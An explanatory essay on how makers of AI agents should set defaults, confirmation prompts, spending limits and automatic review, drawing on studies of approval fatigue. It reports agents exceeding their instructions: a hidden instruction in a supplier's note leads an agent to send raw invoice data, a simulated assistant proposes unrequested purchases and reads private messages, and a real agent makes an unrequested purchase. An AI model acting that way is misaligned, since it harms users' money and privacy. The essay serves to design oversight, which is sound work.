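An assistant that saves people time is unlikely to count as addictive, so Article 17 probably wouldn't decide whether it could be on by default. Compulsive use builds up over weeks, so a person who notices it can turn the feature off and avoid most of the later harm. This reasoning behind the off switch is less convincing for an agent, which can empty an account before the user knows the agent exists.

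The rest of the proposal makes a similar distinction. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, virtual currencies in games would be off by default for minors until a parent approved them. Consumers would also have to choose expressly how far an agent may make contracts for them. The Commission accepted an off switch where adults risk their time, but required a more active choice for children and automated contracts.

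Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether offering an off switch would excuse designs covered by Article 17 that may already be unlawful under the general ban on manipulation. The text doesn't make this clear, and the answer matters for any default-on feature with an off switch. A switch shouldn't excuse such designs, just as a refund policy doesn't excuse a misleading advertisement.

### Sorting the assistant's actions

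A software maker can decide how to treat each function by asking whether the user can undo what it does, how much harm a serious mistake would cause, and who else it affects. The maker should judge by the worst plausible outcome, since the typical one is nearly always harmless.

| Function | Can the user undo it? | Cost of a serious mistake | Effect on others | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts replies | Yes, by deleting the draft | A few seconds | None until the user sends it | May be on by default, as a button |
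| Accepts meetings | Usually, by withdrawing | A missed appointment or a wasted journey | Others plan around the answer and learn when the user is free | Required choice, limited to contacts the user selects |
| Cancels subscriptions | Not always | A lost price or deleted files | Family members may share the service | Opt-in, with a confirmation prompt each time |
| Pays invoices | Often not | Possibly everything in the account | Small in most cases | Opt-in, with named suppliers and a spending limit |

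Drafting gets the lightest rule because a person still decides whether to send the email, and requiring a button press keeps the assistant from reading messages that nobody has asked it to answer.

Meetings are the hardest case to decide. Preferences differ a lot (a salesperson may want every invitation accepted, a doctor almost none), and most users know their own calendars well enough to answer a question about them. Carroll and colleagues favour requiring a choice under these conditions. Mistakes usually do the user little harm, but their effect on other people justifies the limit on contacts.

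Cancelling subscriptions and paying invoices both require opt-in, but they need different safeguards afterwards. Someone may cancel a few subscriptions a year, so a prompt for each one takes little time and can prevent a loss that no refund would repair. Invoices arrive more often and many repeat, so standing authority within a limit suits them better. With a limit of $200 a month, false invoices could take at most $200 in any month, so the limit reduces *L* even if the assistant gets no better at spotting fraud.

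These rules require separate switches. Because the assistant has only one switch, its maker would have to apply the strictest rule to the whole feature and make people opt in to drafting as well.

A maker can qualify a function for a lighter rule by changing what the function can do. If the assistant scheduled each cancellation for the end of the billing period and kept the account's files until then, users could reverse most mistakes. But a delay helps only people who learn of the action in time, so a two-day wait before each payment may do nothing for passive users.

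Better performance alone is a weaker reason to relax an opt-in rule. Before turning on payments for everyone, a software maker should be able to show measurements of how often the assistant makes serious errors, including when people try to deceive it, and should accept the remaining losses. It would still need the user's authorization to spend the money.

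## How to ask for confirmation so that people decide

A user may opt in to automatic payments on condition that the assistant asks before paying anyone new. That protects the user only if they consider the question. If they press "approve" every time, the money leaves the account just as it would without prompts, and the maker can say that the user agreed. Psychologists call people's declining response to a repeated signal habituation. Researchers who study AI agents usually call it approval fatigue.

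### Permission screens and security warnings

Early Android phones listed an app's permissions, such as access to text messages or the camera, just before installation. The owner could accept the whole list or cancel. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones in a laboratory. In both studies, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during an installation, and 42% of the laboratory group didn't know the list existed. Only 3% of the online group correctly answered three questions about what particular permissions allowed. Still, a fifth of the laboratory group could describe a time when permissions had made them cancel an installation.

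In 2015, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them security warnings, and found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Anthony Vance and colleagues followed people for three weeks as they installed apps. Participants heeded permission warnings less and less, but the decline was much slower when the warnings kept changing in appearance. In a companion experiment, attention partly recovered between workdays.

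People heed some warnings more than others. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings in 2013. Users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but a third of Firefox's, and they clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious sites. The two browsers had different users, but such large gaps suggest that a warning's content and design matter as well as its frequency.

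### How often people approve what agents ask

Most of the data on AI agents comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which for a long time asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97%. Measuring attention requires inserting a request that the user should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers by replacing the command shown in one prompt, partway through a coding session, with a clearly dangerous one. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or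 more prompts.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, and people probably take more care when their own files are at risk. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who had already got through 50 prompts may have been quicker clickers from the start. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automatic check. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% is too low for ordinary prompts to be the main protection against a dangerous command.

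Many users turn off confirmation prompts altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by the 750th session. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible when the user is at the screen, but an email assistant may pay bills overnight, when the user isn't watching.

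Smaller studies suggest why people turn prompts off. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 people who use AI agents, found that only 3 read permission prompts carefully and 13 pressed "Always Allow" to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. How users reviewed actions was a factor in 105, and in 80 the users had let the agent act without asking, some because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Based on research with software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust, since people also approve out of habit, fatigue or deadline pressure.

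### Coding-tool users and other people

Users of Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to a separate analysis by Anthropic. They may face more confirmation prompts in a day than the user of an email assistant faces in a month, so they have more reason to tire of being asked. They also know more about software, and can often restore an earlier version of a file. But even an expert can learn little about a script's effects from a request to run it, while anyone can understand "Pay €400 to a plumber".

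The closest evidence about people outside the software industry comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 Americans from this group supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and payments. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group of participants was asked to approve each action. For the second group, an AI model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

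| | Ask every time | Model reviews first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people asked to approve every action accepted about 73% of them overall, far below the 97% in Claude Code. They had more to refuse, because over a third of the actions were unrequested, and they read plain descriptions instead of commands. These differences make it unsafe to apply the coding figures directly to consumers.

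Yan's results also contradict the idea that fewer prompts make people more careful. In the second group, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to users, who saw only ten prompts each but still approved 46% of those actions. The study took about 11 minutes, though, so it couldn't show how people would respond to weeks of prompts.

People who wrote their own rules were the least protected. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan can't say why, but setting rules may have made people feel that they had already made the important decisions. All three groups reported a similarly high sense of control, so a maker can't use satisfaction surveys to check whether its prompts work. Yan recruited extra people for the third group after random assignment had ended, but found much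 the same pattern among the original participants.

### When to ask, and how much to cover

Asking at first use interrupts the user once. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would have consumers choose among its three levels of confirmation this way. But people answer before they know which cases will arise. In Yan's study, participants said in advance that the assistant should never take certain actions. When 56 of these came up during the simulated day, participants approved 24. They may have changed their minds for good reasons once they saw the details, or given in because the request was in front of them.

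If an assistant asks for confirmation just before it acts, the user can see the amount, the recipient and the reason. In 2015, Android began asking for a permission when an app first needed it, but it usually kept the answer, so the timing helped only with the first request. In a field study that year by Primal Wijesekera and colleagues, the 36 participants would have liked to block about a third of apps' requests for protected data, and their view depended on what they were doing at the time. An email assistant could therefore ask at first use whether it may pay invoices at all, then ask again when a payment differs from those the user had in mind.

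Approving a plan groups several actions into one decision. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. People evidently engage with plans, although many rejections may mean "do it another way" and have nothing to do with safety. No experiment here tested whether approving a plan prevents more harm than approving each step. Plan approval also can't cover risks that arise later, such as a malicious email that the agent reads after the user has approved the plan.

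One answer can also cover similar future actions, and then it matters how broad the group is. Yan's category "spend money" included both an airport ride that the user needed and a lounge pass that nobody had asked for, so neither "allow" nor "never" suited it. *Options, Not Clicks* tested narrower permissions, such as sending email only to addresses at one company. When the software offered these permissions, people granted them 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts. People in this sample of 16 were willing to use narrow rules, but the experiment doesn't show that the rules stopped any harmful actions.

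A maker can also reduce prompts by giving the agent a sandbox, a confined space where it may act freely. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey, cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. The survey also warns that the method depends on someone setting the boundary correctly. For the example assistant, the drafts folder works as a sandbox.

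### What a prompt should show

The best-tested design choice is a preview of the action. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers one of four kinds of confirmation prompt and had each judge 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. In one example, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note then led the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called "report", which it asked permission to send. The auditor was an approved recipient and the file name looked harmless, so a prompt that described only the last step gave no sign of the problem.

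| The prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action, with file and recipient | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

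Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The advantage of the last version over the log is less certain, because after adjustment the difference could have been anywhere from 20 points better to 4 points worse. Even with the best prompt, people approved a quarter of the unsafe requests, and approvals of safe requests fell slightly. Half the requests were unsafe, which must have kept the volunteers alert, so somebody who sees one bad request a year will probably do worse.

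Every prompt from the example assistant should therefore state the action, the amount or content, the recipient and the user's own instruction, such as "You asked me to pay regular suppliers. This invoice is from a company you have never paid." The maker should take these facts from the payment itself, because if the agent writes the description, whatever misled the agent can mislead the user too.

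*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts also show whether the user can reverse the action, and that irreversible actions get a stronger warning or second confirmation. This is sound because it reserves the unusual screen for rare cases, and Vance and colleagues' experiment suggests that people keep noticing warnings that look different.

### Limits, delays, logs and expiry

A spending limit, such as $200 a month for invoices, protects even people who read nothing, provided the payment system enforces it and the agent can't raise it. A limit per payment isn't enough, because a fraudster can send ten small invoices. None of the experiments above tested whether people choose sensible limits.

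A delay before an action gives the user time to cancel it. Gmail, for example, can hold a sent message for up to 30 seconds. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible agent actions but didn't test it. A countdown is an opt-out for one action, because the action goes ahead if the user does nothing. The reasons people keep defaults therefore apply to it too. A countdown suits a reply to a colleague when the user is watching it go out. For a payment at night, the software should cancel if the user hasn't approved by the end of the delay.

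Logs help people find mistakes and prove them to a bank, but only after the event. A readable log should have one line for each thing that happened in the world, such as "Paid $62 to the water company", with a button to reverse it where possible. Technical steps can go underneath. In a study by Hossain and colleagues, participants made better decisions with a log than without one, but they had it in front of them while deciding and took more than twice as long as with a short description. Hossain and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a display that helped people find an agent's errors faster increased their false confidence.

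Permission that expires limits the damage from a careless "always allow". Since 2020, Android has let people grant some permissions for one occasion and has withdrawn permissions from apps they haven't used for months. An email assistant needs a slightly different rule, because it uses its permission every week even if the user has forgotten granting it. The maker could let permission to pay a supplier lapse after a year, or when the user hasn't opened the log for three months. This recommendation is untested. If all permissions expired on the same day, users would click through the renewal screen too.

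### Automatic review

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue with Claude Code's "auto mode". An AI model checks each action, as in GitHub's assisted permissions, but it blocks risky actions instead of referring them straight to the user. The agent then looks for another way or asks for approval. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same for most of its Claude apps. People who had chosen another default kept it.

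The company had therefore changed the "asking first" switch for everyone who had never touched it. Its evidence supports the change for people who approve everything, but is weaker for careful users. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of the check on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, the check missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed. A model makes the same mistake if it takes "clean up my subscriptions" as permission to cancel them, when the user may only want a list.

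An automatic check also loses much of its value if it refers every doubtful case to a person, as Yan's second group showed. The software should refuse the most clearly dangerous actions, such as sending passwords to a stranger, and make the user do them by hand.

### What browsers and payment services ask

Google's browser agent, Gemini in Chrome, combines several of these methods. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the user describes a task, reviews a plan and presses "Start Task". Gemini "aims to" ask again before it sends messages, changes data, submits forms or schedules events. It may hand control back to the user to complete a payment, accept terms of service or open an account. The browser history marks the sites Gemini visited, and users can turn the feature off in settings. Google tells users they are responsible for what Gemini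 does, including unexpected purchases.

These confirmations aren't equally reliable. According to Google's explanation, quoted by 9to5Google, Chrome checks a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, before the agent may open one. Before a purchase or a message, the agent "will try to pause". The fixed list works even when a web page has manipulated the model, but the pause depends on the model detecting what it is about to do. This second safeguard can fail, as it did in early 2025 when OpenAI's Operator spent $31 on a dozen eggs for a newspaper columnist, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people.

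Automatic approval is the default in one version of the side panel for Anthropic's browser agent, according to the company's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. In every mode, however, Claude must ask before it enters potentially sensitive information or changes permission settings, and it is not allowed to make purchases, create accounts or permanently delete anything. Users can also review and withdraw the permissions they have given to individual sites.

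OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four permission levels for apps that people connect to ChatGPT: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, and allow everything. The last is not in the standard account-wide menu, though it may be available for a single app. Actions that may need more review include sending an email, deleting a file and making a purchase. A user can also approve one action without changing the general setting.

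Payment companies can enforce limits outside the agent. Beeble, a software company, writes on its blog that people who let an AI agent pay through Visa must set spending limits, such as $200 per transaction or a monthly cap. For most purchases, a phone notification shows the item, price and shop, and the user taps to confirm. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, an open standard published in September 2025, records permission in signed "mandates". Shoppers who are present sign for the exact items and price, while those who want the agent to buy later sign a mandate with an expiry date and conditions such as a maximum price. These systems put limits and expiry dates into practice, but that isn't evidence that people set them well.

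### Forty actions a week

Suppose the example assistant can now also send the replies it drafts, and a user has opted in to everything. In one invented week it takes 40 actions:

| Action | Known recipient | New recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a reply | 24 | 4 |
| Accepts a meeting | 8 | 1 |
| Pays an invoice | 1 | 1 |
| Cancels a subscription | 1 | 0 |

The maker could ask every time, or only when a payment or message goes to someone new. If each decision takes 33 seconds, as with the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the comparison is:

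| | Ask every time | Ask about new recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 40 | 6 |
| Time | 22 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Payments without review | 0 | 1 |
| Cancellations without review | 0 | 1 |
| Messages without review | 0 | 32 |

Asking every time leaves nothing unreviewed on paper. Whether it stops more mistakes depends on how much attention the extra 34 prompts use up. Let *s* be the share of serious mistakes that fall among the actions the narrower rule covers, *f* the chance that a user catches a mistake when prompts are few, and *m* the chance when they are many. The narrower rule stops more mistakes if:

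> *s* × *f* > *m*

Suppose 70% of serious mistakes involve new recipients, since stolen data and payments for false invoices usually go to strangers. At the catch rates from Anthropic's test, 17% early in a session and 5% after many prompts, asking only about new recipients would stop about 12% of serious mistakes, and asking every time would stop 5%. If people caught 60% however often they were asked, the figures would be 42% and 60%. Asking only about new recipients stops more mistakes when the extra prompts would reduce the catch rate by more than 30%.

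People will tire less from 40 prompts spread over a week than from 50 in one session, because their attention recovers between days. The maker would have to test this with its own users, for example by getting their agreement to insert harmless fake requests that they ought to refuse.

It can also improve the narrower rule without adding many prompts. Asking about each cancellation adds one prompt in this week and none in most others. Because criminals often impersonate real suppliers, the assistant should identify suppliers by bank account and treat a familiar name with new account details as a new supplier. If these changes raise *s* to 90%, the narrower rule works better once the extra prompts reduce the user's attention by a tenth.

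That leaves one payment and 32 messages without review. A monthly limit caps the payment. The messages go to people the user knows, but a message could still have the wrong file attached, so the assistant should ask before sending any file and hold messages without files for 30 seconds.
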